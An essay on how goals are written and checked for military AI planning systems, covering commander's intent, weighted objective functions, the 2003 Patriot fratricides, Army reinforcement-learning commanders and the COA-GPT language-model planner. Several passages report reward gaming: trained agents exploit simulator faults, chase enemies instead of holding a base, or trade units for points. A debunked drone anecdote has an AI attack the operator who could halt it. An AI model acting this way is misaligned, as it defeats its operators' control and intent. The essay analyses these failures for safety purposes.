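# Setting and Checking the Goals of Military AI Planning Systems

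## What commanders want and what a planning program can be given

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2019) describes military planning as the search for workable ways to get from an unacceptable situation to an acceptable one. An AI planning system is a program that does part of this search, proposing plans or carrying them out, by looking for the actions that best meet a goal somebody has written down. The goal may be a score, a set of rules, a logical formula or a few paragraphs of text. Whoever writes it must do so well enough that a program pursuing it does what the commander wants, and the commander needs a way to check that it does, preferably before the system can cause harm.

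Armies had a version of this problem long before they had computers, because officers also act on goals that other people have written down.

### How an order works

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and its commander orders a battalion to take a bridge. The order states the mission, often in a single sentence that covers who, what, when, where and why, such as "The battalion seizes the bridge by dawn so that the rest of the brigade can cross." The order also includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends. The end state describes that situation as a set of conditions that, once met, mean the operation has achieved its purpose. Here the conditions might be that the bridge can still carry tanks and that no enemy gun is in range of it.

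The order also sets limits. A constraint is a condition a plan must satisfy no matter how well it does otherwise, such as keeping artillery fire away from the town's hospital. Rules of engagement, which come from higher authority, define when and against whom soldiers may use force.

The battalion's staff then works out several courses of action, or candidate plans for carrying out the mission, and compares them before the commander picks one. In NATO doctrine, this comparison comes between analyzing the mission and writing the final plan, and it is the step that seems best suited to a computer.

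The brigade commander mostly leaves out the method. Officers call this approach mission command. The superior explains what to achieve and why, and the subordinate decides how. The Prussian army began to develop the idea early in the nineteenth century, when forces had grown so large that commanders operated miles apart and sent messages by horse. A subordinate who waited for instructions would miss the chance to act. NATO's commanders adopted the idea in the 1970s, and the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) bases it on competence, trust and shared understanding, among other things. Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* quotes an old rule that the higher the headquarters, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each level below adding only the precision it finds necessary.

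A good order is deliberately incomplete. The subordinate fills the gaps from training, doctrine and knowing the commander. The researchers Pigeau and McCann call this unspoken part implicit intent. "Capture the hill" may mean "capture the hill with as little damage as possible", and an officer who has served under that commander for a year will know that.

Commanders leave unstated some of the outcomes they would hate. In the 1990s, the psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 statements of commander's intent and found that all but one included the end state. His list of what people convey when they explain their intent also includes "antigoals", the results to avoid. Yet the definitions of intent in British, Swedish, Canadian, American and NATO manuals from around 2010 do not mention antigoals. This omission does little harm between people, because a battalion commander already knows not to shell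 the brigade's own engineers.

Subordinates sometimes fill the gaps in an order wrongly. A common safeguard is the back brief, in which they restate the order to the commander so that misunderstandings show before anyone acts. In an experiment that Shattuck and Woods published in 2000, company commanders received a battalion order that included the battalion commander's intent. The experimenters then changed the situation and compared what the company commanders did with what their superior had intended. The two matched in 34% of cases. This is a single experiment, but it gives some reason to doubt any standard for programs that assumes a human subordinate would simply understand what the commander wants.

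A human subordinate can also notice when following orders would no longer serve their purpose. The Swedish-led battalion in the United Nations force in Bosnia in the 1990s had the job of protecting civilians, but its rules and instructions sometimes got in the way. Its commanders disregarded the orders that conflicted with this purpose, which they could do because they knew what the orders were for.

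### A condition to reach

A planning program has only its specification (the goal as someone gave it to the system) and whatever its designers or training built in. The simplest specification is a condition that is either true or false, such as "our troops hold the bridge". The program looks for a series of actions that ends with the condition true.

Yes-or-no goals were the dominant approach in AI planning when Wellman and Doyle (1991) explained what is wrong with them in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*. Such a goal divides all possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that don't, but it doesn't rank the states within either group. If one plan takes the bridge without loss and another loses half the battalion taking it, both reach the goal, so the goal can't be used to choose between them. If no plan can take the bridge by dawn, then taking it an hour late and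 never leaving camp count as equal failures, and the goal gives the planner no guidance.

Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has them can differ in how long it took, how good the bananas are and whether the monkey slipped on a peel. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without. A monkey that considers only the goal will therefore choose badly, and anyone who judges it by the goal alone will find nothing wrong.

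What does it mean, then, to have a goal? Wellman and Doyle answer with a comparison in which everything else stays the same. Write g for the goal and b for a description of the rest of the outcome. Then g is a goal if, for every b where the comparison is possible,

(g, b) is at least as good as (not g, b).

This claim does not compare (g, b) with (not g, c), where the rest of the world turns out differently, and real plans nearly always change the rest of the world. With several goals, the definition ranks one plan above another only if the first reaches every goal the second does and all the remaining consequences are identical, so most pairs of plans stay unranked. Reaching a goal can even leave the planner worse off because of the plan's other consequences.

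Two further results bear on military orders. The first is that wanting a combination does not imply wanting its parts, so a planner that splits a goal into subgoals may pursue something nobody wanted. A commander who wants a company across the river and artillery in place to support it may well prefer no company across to a company across alone. The second concerns goals that hold only in some circumstances. "Wear a raincoat" is a poor goal because a raincoat is a nuisance when it isn't raining, so Wellman and Doyle suggest replacing it with the deeper goal, "be dry". Commander's intent does much the same for a task. An officer who is ordered to seize a bridge, but knows that the brigade just needs to get across the river, can forget about the bridge if the river turns out to be fordable.

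Conditions are still useful because they are much easier to compute with than a full account of preferences, and Wellman and Doyle wanted to keep them as a convenient approximation to one. Where success is uncertain, a program can rank plans by their probability of reaching the condition, which works when success or failure is almost all that matters. Designers can also write conditions about order and timing ("do not cross until the guns are silent") in temporal logic, a formal language. But a commander who cares how much is achieved, how soon, and with what losses and resources needs a specification that can express degrees of success.

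### A score to maximise

An objective function is a formula that gives each possible outcome or plan a number, which the system tries to make as large as possible. The commonest kind is a weighted sum. The designer picks the attributes that matter, such as time and losses, converts each to a common scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and multiplies each by a weight. For a plan a with n attributes,

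V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a),

where vᵢ(a) is the plan's score on attribute i, and the weights wᵢ are positive numbers that add up to 1.

A force could seize the bridge in two ways. A direct attack takes 3 hours and loses 6 vehicles, while a march around the flank takes 7 hours and loses 3. In this example, the time score falls evenly from 1 at 2 hours to 0 at 12 hours, and the loss score falls evenly from 1 with no vehicles lost to 0 with 10 lost.

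| | Time score | Loss score | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct attack | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.65** | 0.60 |
| Flank march | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | **0.62** |

Moving a tenth of the weight from time to losses reverses the choice, because the weights set an exchange rate between hours and vehicles. With equal weights, a vehicle is worth one hour, so the four hours saved by the direct attack outweigh the three extra vehicles lost. With weights of 0.4 for time and 0.6 for losses, a vehicle is worth an hour and a half, so the three vehicles are worth four and a half hours, which is more than the attack saves. A commander can have a sensible opinion about how many hours a vehicle is worth, but would find it much harder to judge whether a weight should be 0.5 or 0.4.

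The scales matter as much as the weights. Suppose a programmer decides that the time score should reach 0 at 22 hours, to leave room for slower plans. The time scores become 0.95 and 0.75, and with equal weights the flank march now wins by 0.725 to 0.675. The weights and everyone's priorities are the same as before, but each hour saved now adds half as much to the time score. I suspect few commanders would think to ask about the scales.

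Human staffs have the same trouble because they use the same formula. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a US Army planning handbook, includes a sample decision matrix for comparing courses of action, and such a matrix is usually a weighted sum laid out as a table. Captain Jonathan Schropfer wrote in *Army Chemical Review* that improper weighting is a common mistake that makes these matrices give incorrect results. Brender (2025), a retired major who has taught the army's planning process, observes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that staffs get used to developing the one plan their commander has already directed, plus two throwaway plans to compare it with. If so, their weights may record the commander's decision more than they guided it, and a programmer who copied them into a planning system might be copying numbers that had little part in choosing the plan.

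A weighted sum also lets a plan make up for any failure by doing well enough on another measure, so enough speed can offset any loss. If enemy reinforcements reach the bridge after 6 hours, the flank march is worthless, yet the formula still gives it half the points for time. The usual remedy is to add hard constraints. "Hold the bridge within 6 hours" rules out the flank march whatever its total score. But constraints can conflict. Adding "lose no more than 5 vehicles" rules out the direct attack too, which leaves the program with no plan and, as with a yes-or-no goal, no indication of which failure would be the least bad.

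Programs that learn by trial and error receive their objective as a reward function, which gives a reward at each step of training. Designers often add intermediate rewards to speed up the learning.

### An instruction in words

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. With one, the commander can skip the formula and use the order itself as the specification, with its purpose, end state and restrictions in ordinary English. Because the model has learned from a great deal of writing about war, it can fill gaps in an order with something that resembles the training officers share. It may well infer, without being told, that the commander wants the bridge intact.

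A model given a text instruction still applies an exchange rate between hours and vehicles. If it recommends the direct attack, it has traded vehicles for time at a rate the instruction doesn't state. A suspicious officer can at least find and dispute the number in a weighted sum, but with a text instruction the officer has to infer the trade-offs from the plans the model proposes, ideally from many of them.

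### What the guns were for

Choosing the right quantity to optimize is hard even without AI. Early in the Second World War, aircraft were seriously damaging British merchant ships in the Mediterranean, and the obvious answer was to give the ships anti-aircraft guns. The guns and their crews were expensive and other units wanted them, and people argued for nearly a year about whether they were worth it. Analysts then checked the records and found that ships under attack shot down the attacking aircraft only about 4% of the time, which suggested that the guns should go elsewhere.

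But the purpose of the guns was to protect the ships. So the analysts changed their measure of effectiveness, the quantity they used to judge whether the guns were achieving their purpose, and compared ships that fired on their attackers with ships that did not. Firing cut the chance of being sunk in a level bombing attack from 25% to 10%, according to *OR in the Atlantic*, Naval Gazing's history of this kind of wartime analysis. The figures for dive-bombing were similar. Gunfire that missed still spoiled the bomber's aim. Over a hundred attacks, the guns saved about fifteen ships, though they shot down only about four aircraft. The analysts reckoned that guns would more than pay for themselves if they halved the chance of sinking, and they actually cut it by a factor of two and a half.

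This was not a controlled experiment. Some ships may have failed to fire because the bomber caught them by surprise, which would make them easier to hit with or without guns. Surprise may therefore explain some of the difference, but the effect is large enough that the conclusion probably holds.

An objective that counts the right benefit can still lead to bad decisions if it leaves out cost. Anti-torpedo nets, which ships hung out on booms, were meant to save ships. They stopped about 85% of one German torpedo type and 20% of another. Given the mix of torpedoes that U-boats carried, and because the nets covered only three quarters of the hull, they protected a ship against about 44% of torpedoes. About 600 ships received nets before there were enough combat records to check their value. Fitting them turned out to have cost about twice as much as the ships and cargoes they had saved were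 worth, before counting maintenance. A planning program set to maximize ships saved, with no term for cost, would have kept recommending nets.

Weiss (1966) thought intuition was as likely to be wrong as right when people work down from national objectives to measures that can guide the design of a rifle or an aircraft. The gun story supports this view, because "aircraft shot down" is a natural but misleading thing to count for an anti-aircraft gun.

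### Two ways to go wrong

A planning program given the first measure, to distribute the guns so as to shoot down as many aircraft as possible, would take the guns off the merchant ships and send them wherever they could shoot down the most aircraft. It would be following the measure correctly, but ships would sink. This is a specification error, a difference between what the commander wants and what has been specified. The best-known military example is a story that US Air Force colonel Tucker Hamilton told in 2023 about a drone ordered to destroy missile sites. The drone killed the operator who could call off its strikes and, after being trained not to do that, destroyed the operator's communication tower instead. The story was a thought experiment, and no such test took place. Hamilton admitted that he had misspoken, and the Air Force denied having run any such simulation, as the fact-checking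 site PolitiFact reported.

An execution error is a difference between what a system is specified to do and what it does. A program with the right goal, to lose as few ships as possible, might still send the guns to the wrong convoy because of a software fault or because somebody entered last week's sailing list.

Execution errors and specification errors call for different checks. Engineers can find an execution error by comparing the system's behaviour with its written requirements. That comparison can't reveal a specification error, because a system that meets the wrong requirements still passes. Finding a specification error requires validation, which means checking that the specification or the system will do what its users want. Whoever does this has to know what the users want, and often the only source is the commander, who may not have decided. Few people know how many hours of delay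 they would accept to avoid losing a vehicle until they see two plans side by side.

The errors are easy to tell apart when the goal is a formula, but hard when it is text. Suppose a language model told to "deny the enemy the bridge" proposes blowing it up on the morning the brigade is due to cross. One officer could reasonably say that the model misread the order and needs fixing, while another could reasonably say that the order was badly written and should be reworded.

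## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot compared radar tracks with rules that engineers had programmed, and did not plan or learn. Investigators could therefore read the rules afterwards and identify which ones were wrong, whereas a system that has learned its behaviour from data has no such list of rules to read.

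The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, says the batteries' job was to stop tactical ballistic missiles, which are short-range rockets. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft.

The Patriot batteries did their main job, defending against ballistic missiles, well. Iraq fired nine at areas under their protection, and none caused damage. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports nine intercepts, while the board was confident of eight and thought the ninth probable.

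### A goal made of settings

In 2003, the goal of defending against missiles existed in a Patriot battery only as a handful of settings, which different people chose at different times.

| Setting | Who chose it | What it decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification criteria | Developers, in software | Which radar tracks counted as missiles |
| Engagement mode | Commanders and operators | Whether the system needed an operator's consent to fire |
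| Launcher status | Commanders and operators | Whether a launcher could fire at all |
| Rules of engagement | Higher command | When a battery could fire without asking permission |

For self-defence against an anti-radiation missile, the settings together amounted roughly to a rule to fire if a track flew like a missile, sent no friendly reply and was heading for the battery. The rule accounted for the result everyone most wanted to avoid, shooting down a friendly aircraft, only by checking for that reply.

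In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would accept a high risk of mistakes. But Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly jets, and when the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was to leave automatic mode off. Ballistic missiles, however, arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it.

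### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado, the second aircraft of a pair, was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado. The computer compared the track with its stored criteria. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system analyzed features including speed, range, altitude and angle of descent. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The crew's screen then showed the aircraft with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile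 coming straight at them.

The battery then tried to identify the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft automatically replies. The battery could send the encrypted form, Mode 4, but the Tornado didn't answer. Its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit might not have displayed. The battery couldn't try Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. The inquiry thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, though a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

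The crew therefore had little information except a missile symbol and the lack of a friendly reply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider view of which aircraft were flying where.

According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives under 10 seconds, and The Cove gives three minutes, though it counts from classification to impact. The inquiry's figure deserves the most weight because its investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. The crew fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have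 changed and the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

### Sorting the causes

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the transponder failure.

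Two of the eight were specification errors. The inquiry thought the classification criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found the rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the computer had labelled a missile. Patriot applied its criteria as written, and the crew complied with the rules of engagement.

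Tighter criteria might have missed a missile that nobody knew Iraq had bought. Deciding how broad to make the criteria means deciding how much danger to friendly aircraft is acceptable in order to catch an unfamiliar missile. With their generic list, the developers made that decision for every battlefield at once, including one crowded with coalition jets.

The other six factors lay outside the specification:

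- **Identification:** The Tornado's IFF had failed, and the battery had no Mode 1 codes.
- **Communication:** The battery was operating on its own. Whoever wrote the return procedures for aircraft had not allowed for where the Patriots stood, and the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.
- **Training:** Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised on generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

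The British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply from the aircraft's transponder would have prevented the shot. But a working transponder would only have hidden the bad criteria until another transponder failed. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Some friendly aircraft could therefore be expected not to reply, and a rule that treated the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile needed to allow for them.

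The board named two more shortfalls. The air defence systems in the region shared far less information than people assumed, which left a battery "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation, displays and software also suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. At that ratio, mistaking one flight in 4,500 for a missile would produce about as many false missiles as real ones. The same error rate would hardly matter in a heavy missile attack, because real missiles would far outnumber false ones.

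### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire at it.

This didn't address the misidentification, and it changed what launcher status meant. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the battalion's command centre also marked the track as a missile. A second battery, nearer the front, then detected the supposed missile and concluded that it was aimed at the battery. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that each unit's report made the other units more confident.

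Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars close to one another and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. If so, one source of interference could mislead several crews at once, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

The officer directing the battle at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were still in automatic mode. Only their standby status was preventing them from firing, so the order had the same effect as an order to fire. The missile flew towards a ballistic missile that did not exist, and its seeker found the F/A-18.

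Central Command's summary describes a deliberate order to launch two missiles. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report by a television journalist who had been embedded with the battalion, gives some support to Hawley's version. Riggs's unnamed sources also say that an order to bring the launchers up set off an automated launch. The dispute may be hard to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

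If Hawley is right, two kinds of error led to this shot. The false track was an execution error, because Patriot was supposed to fire at missiles and there was no missile. The launch was a specification error, because the officer wanted the battery to be ready but, under its settings, the order caused it to fire. A back brief that included what the order would do might have caught the second error, but the crews believed they had only seconds to act.

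### Supervising a machine that is usually right

In both cases, people were at the controls but didn't stop the shots. In 2004, Michael Vane, the Army general responsible for air defence at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot since the late 1970s, thought it was in many respects unreasonable to call for reliable supervision of such a system. When a machine takes over a task, the operator has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Each uneventful day makes checking seem less necessary. Operators who no longer run engagements themselves also lose practice and their sense of what is happening around them, so when something odd appears they must first work out the situation. Overruling the machine takes more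 expertise than following its advice, because operators need to understand how it classifies targets.

The Army's training for Patriot crews emphasized "rote drills", in the words of its own investigation, and inexperienced people often held key positions. Tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying targets, but Hawley found that operator training did not cover this problem. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known weakness and never tested whether they could. This was a failure of validation, and the Pentagon now requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons.

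Ding traces the problem further back, to the system's development, when developers asked for operators' views only after the design was nearly finished. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better with so little time and information.

Some crews doubted the system. Before the invasion, the battalion that later shot down the F/A-18 saw false missiles on its screens in Kuwait, and Riggs was present when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at soldiers not to shoot. They told Riggs they had nearly hit a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army document, nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's trainer on site couldn't reproduce the false tracks for practice. The soldiers knew that some of the missiles they saw were false, but struggled to tell which.

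On the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, the track looked unlike any false missile the crew had seen. Pressing one tab would have shown whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check. About 100 miles to the south, another battery had orders to fire at the second F/A-18, whose symbol had also changed to a missile. That crew had more time, examined the flight data and held its fire. These details come from unnamed sources, but they suggest that having a few more seconds and checking the right data could matter as much as scepticism.

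Hawley has a stake in the argument because he warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992. But the Defense Science Board, which finished its investigation before Hawley's team reported, also criticized training operators to trust the software and recommended giving them more control.

### What changed

After a Patriot battery shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A battery often can't wait for permission when a ballistic missile is coming, so the order left Patriot largely unusable for the rest of the war, though fortunately no more ballistic missiles came.

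Some units continued to keep their launchers on standby. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes how the Army later replaced this workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley saw the Army slowly backing away from fully automatic operation. Hawley still thinks a high level of automation is right against a mass missile attack, when having to consent to every shot could overwhelm the crew. The right setting therefore depends on the threat, and someone has to notice when the threat changes.

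The British inquiry's reviewer recommended checking every aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system after take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The US Army taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training, but did not lengthen it much.

In a 2006 operational test of new software and a larger command team, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", in Hawley's words. Hawley reported in 2017 that they still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The problem extends beyond Patriot. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile, as Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts.

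## The US Army's simulated commander: from a points score to written guidance

Patriot's engineers wrote rules for recognizing a missile, and investigators could read those rules afterwards. The US Army Research Laboratory instead gave a planning program a score and let it learn how to command a force by trial and error over many thousands of simulated battles. This method is called reinforcement learning.

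The laboratory tried this to avoid the long and expensive rewrites that older military planning tools required. In *First-Year Report of ARL Director’s Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*, Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) review tools from the 1990s and 2000s, some of which they had worked on. Each tool needed a precise, hand-written description of the problem, which had to be rewritten to add a new weapon or tactic. A learning program needs little more than a simulator and a reward function, so the reward function becomes the main way to tell the program what the commander wants.

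### One mission, two scores

The laboratory used a fictional operation called TigerClaw, which military experts at Fort Benning, Georgia, had written for a captains' course. A task force attacks across a dry riverbed to seize an objective called Lion, so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. An officer would understand that the riverbed and the enemy matter because the division has to get past them.

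Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues trained an artificial commander for TigerClaw in two simulators, each with its own reward function (*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, 2021). One was StarCraft II, a commercial science-fiction strategy game, in which they gave units the symbols and rough abilities of tanks, infantry and helicopters. The other was OpSim, a military simulator that connects to the software in Army command posts.

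| Event | StarCraft II | OpSim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy unit destroyed | +10 | +1 |
| Friendly unit destroyed | −10 | −1 |
| Enemy unit damaged | 0 | +0.5 |
| Friendly unit damaged | 0 | −0.5 |
| Progress towards the objective | +10 for crossing the riverbed, −10 for going back | −0.01 per kilometre from the goal, at every step |

Neither function has a term for the division getting through.

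### What a kilometre costs

For a single step of an OpSim battle, the reward is

r = (enemy destroyed − friendly destroyed) + 0.5 × (enemy damaged − friendly damaged) − 0.01 × d,

where d is the distance from the goal in kilometres. The program's score is the total over the whole battle.

Trading one unit for one unit scores zero, so a battle in which each side loses ten units gets the same score for losses as one in which neither side loses any. The distance term then favours attacking, because a force that stays 10 km from its goal loses 0.1 points per step. After 100 steps it has lost 10 points, as many as it would lose for ten units.

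How bad that is depends on how long a step lasts, which is a setting in OpSim. If an engineer halves the length of a step, an hour of waiting contains twice as many steps and the penalty for it doubles, while the penalty for a destroyed unit stays at one point. This halves the value of lives relative to time, even though nobody has changed the weights. The 2021 paper doesn't give the length of a step, but the figures in *Peering Through the Fog of War*, a follow-up by Park, Logie and colleagues (2022), work out to 300 steps for a five-hour battle, or one a minute. Many commanders would happily wait ten minutes for their artillery, but at that rate, doing so 10 km short of the goal is penalized as heavily as losing a unit, which in OpSim can be a whole company of tanks.

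The sum also depends on how the program counts distance when there are several units, which the 2021 paper doesn't specify. In the follow-up, units have their own goal locations, and a unit without one loses points for moving. If the program adds up the distances of all 13 units on a side, a force whose units are each 10 km from their goals loses 1.3 points a minute, which is worse than losing a company every minute. If it takes the average, the force loses 0.1 points a minute. It is also unclear whether a destroyed unit keeps losing points for its distance. If it doesn't, a unit stuck 10 km from its goal with more than a quarter of an hour left would lose fewer points by being destroyed than by surviving.

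The printed formula is probably incomplete. Goecks and colleagues report an average score of 195 for the friendly force. With 13 enemy units, and one reward for damaging each unit and another for destroying it, the maximum score is 19.5, and the distance term can only lower that. The program must have counted something else, perhaps individual vehicles, or the same loss several times. An officer who checked the published formula line by line would still not have been checking the specification the program was trained on.

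Engineers also choose numbers like these for reasons unrelated to the mission. Park and colleagues scaled each part of their reward to lie between −2 and 2. Such scaling usually makes training more stable, but it also sets how much ground counts relative to lives in the reward.

### What the trained commanders did

The OpSim commander trained on 212,000 simulated battles, which took 44 hours on a supercomputer. Goecks and colleagues then compared it over 100 battles with a commander that followed rules military experts had written from Army doctrine. Friendly losses averaged 0.4 units under the trained commander and about 4 under the rule-based one, while enemy losses averaged 8.4 and 5.4. The trained commander sent its tank and fighting-infantry companies to fight and kept its more vulnerable units away from the fighting.

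The odd exchange rate did no visible harm, perhaps because the program had found a plan with few losses to trade. In a harder battle, the rate might have determined who died. The paper reports casualties but not how often the force completed its mission.

The follow-up does better on this point, because Park and colleagues watched videos of the commander at four stages of training. At first it moved units at random. After 30,000 battles it had learned to attack with Apache helicopters, but the ground units still failed to reach their goals. By 420,000 battles it was calling in artillery. By 950,000, a tank company was taking a northern route that the human planners had not chosen, avoiding detection and attacking the enemy's artillery, and the force reached its objectives. Park and colleagues also warn that a reward based on enemy and friendly losses can teach a program to avoid fighting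 altogether. They added the goal locations partly to bring in the order's intent of securing those places, so the program received that intent as a set of coordinates.

The StarCraft II results are harder to interpret. In 2021, the trained commander scored slightly higher than a human player and lost fewer units, but the human played only ten battles. *Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022) used the same scoring and reported a very different result. The human lost 2.8 units on average and destroyed 17, while a program that learned from images by plain reinforcement learning lost 13.6 and destroyed 15. Counting only the units lost on each side, the human earned about 142 points a battle and the program about 15.

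That was an execution error, since the program did badly by its own score. Waytowich and colleagues kept the score and changed the training. They started the program near the end of a battle that a human had played, then moved the starting point back as it improved. Its losses fell to 2.9 units. The same reward function had produced one commander that lost most of its force and another that preserved it, so no one could have determined which one they had by reading the function.

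A different scenario produced what looks like a specification error. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (Dabholkar, Hare et al., 2023) describes a battle in which the friendly force defends Fort Irwin, an Army base in California. To encourage defence, the designers removed the points for advancing and kept only those for losses. The trained program chased the enemy aggressively. It earned nothing for holding Fort Irwin, so it had no incentive to stay near it, although attacking may be a good way to defend a base.

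Programs also exploited faults in the simulators. In early experiments with a scenario built around a riverbed with only a few crossing points, armoured vehicles drove across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. Goecks and colleagues say that people often discover such tricks only by examining the trained program's behaviour closely. Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022) point out in *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control* that the exploits also revealed weaknesses in OpSim and helped strengthen it.

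Goecks and colleagues were more worried that a trained commander would sacrifice units for a higher final score. Under the StarCraft II scoring, a unit that crosses the riverbed, destroys one enemy and then dies earns 10 points, while a unit that stays safely at home earns none. A bigger penalty for losses would discourage such sacrifices but might also discourage crossing, and the team found it hard to balance the two.

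### Planning from a paragraph

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) replaced the trained commander with a language model. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now several generations old, and a version of GPT-4 that could also take images. Neither model had any training on TigerClaw, so all their information about the battle came from the prompt, the material a model receives before it answers.

The prompt describes the model as a military commander's assistant and requires it to give every friendly unit exactly one command, either to move to a point and fight any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. It then gives a few sentences of doctrine, which mostly name types of manoeuvre, attack and defence. After that it states the mission, which is to cross the river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize Lion East. It also gives the coordinates of four bridges and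 the type and exact position of every unit on both sides. The image version adds a satellite picture with the units drawn on it.

The model returns a plan with a name, a short description of the strategy and a command for each unit. Other software draws the commands as arrows on a map. The commander can then comment in ordinary English, and the model revises the plan until the commander approves it. The model writes the first draft in seconds, whereas the reinforcement learning programs needed about 112,000 simulated battles to learn this one scenario.

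This works somewhat like a back brief, but the description can include things that the commands don't. One sample plan is described as securing bridgeheads at several places and then making a concentrated attack on Lion East. But each unit gets a single command at the start and follows it for the rest of the battle, so nothing makes the attack wait for the bridgeheads. A commander who read only the description would be approving a sequence that isn't in the commands.

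To test the effect of comments, Goecks and Waytowich wrote two in advance and applied them to every plan. In the first, they told the model to have both friendly aviation units attack the enemy's aviation unit. In the second, they told it to send only the scouts to one of the bridges and split the other ground units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. In the example they show, the model followed both comments.

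Fixed comments allow a fair comparison between versions, but they leave out the hard part of the commander's job, which is noticing what is wrong with a particular plan. They also prescribe the method, which mission command leaves to the subordinate. The experiment shows that the model could carry out a correction. It did not test whether the model could understand a purpose, because the model was never given one.

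### What the score measured

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. Even without comments, the text-only version scored higher on average than all the reinforcement learning programs. Comments raised the scores further, and the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert. This is a strong result because COA-GPT had to commit to its whole plan at the start, while the expert and the learning programs could steer their units throughout the battle.

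Yet COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did, even after both comments. Goecks and Waytowich think the single command may explain this, since units couldn't adjust as the battle developed. The plans still scored higher than the learning programs. The score counts only river crossings, enemy losses and friendly losses, and COA-GPT destroyed about as many enemies as the learning programs, so its lead probably came from sending more units across the river. A crossing earns 10 points, which cancels the 10-point penalty for losing that unit on the far bank.

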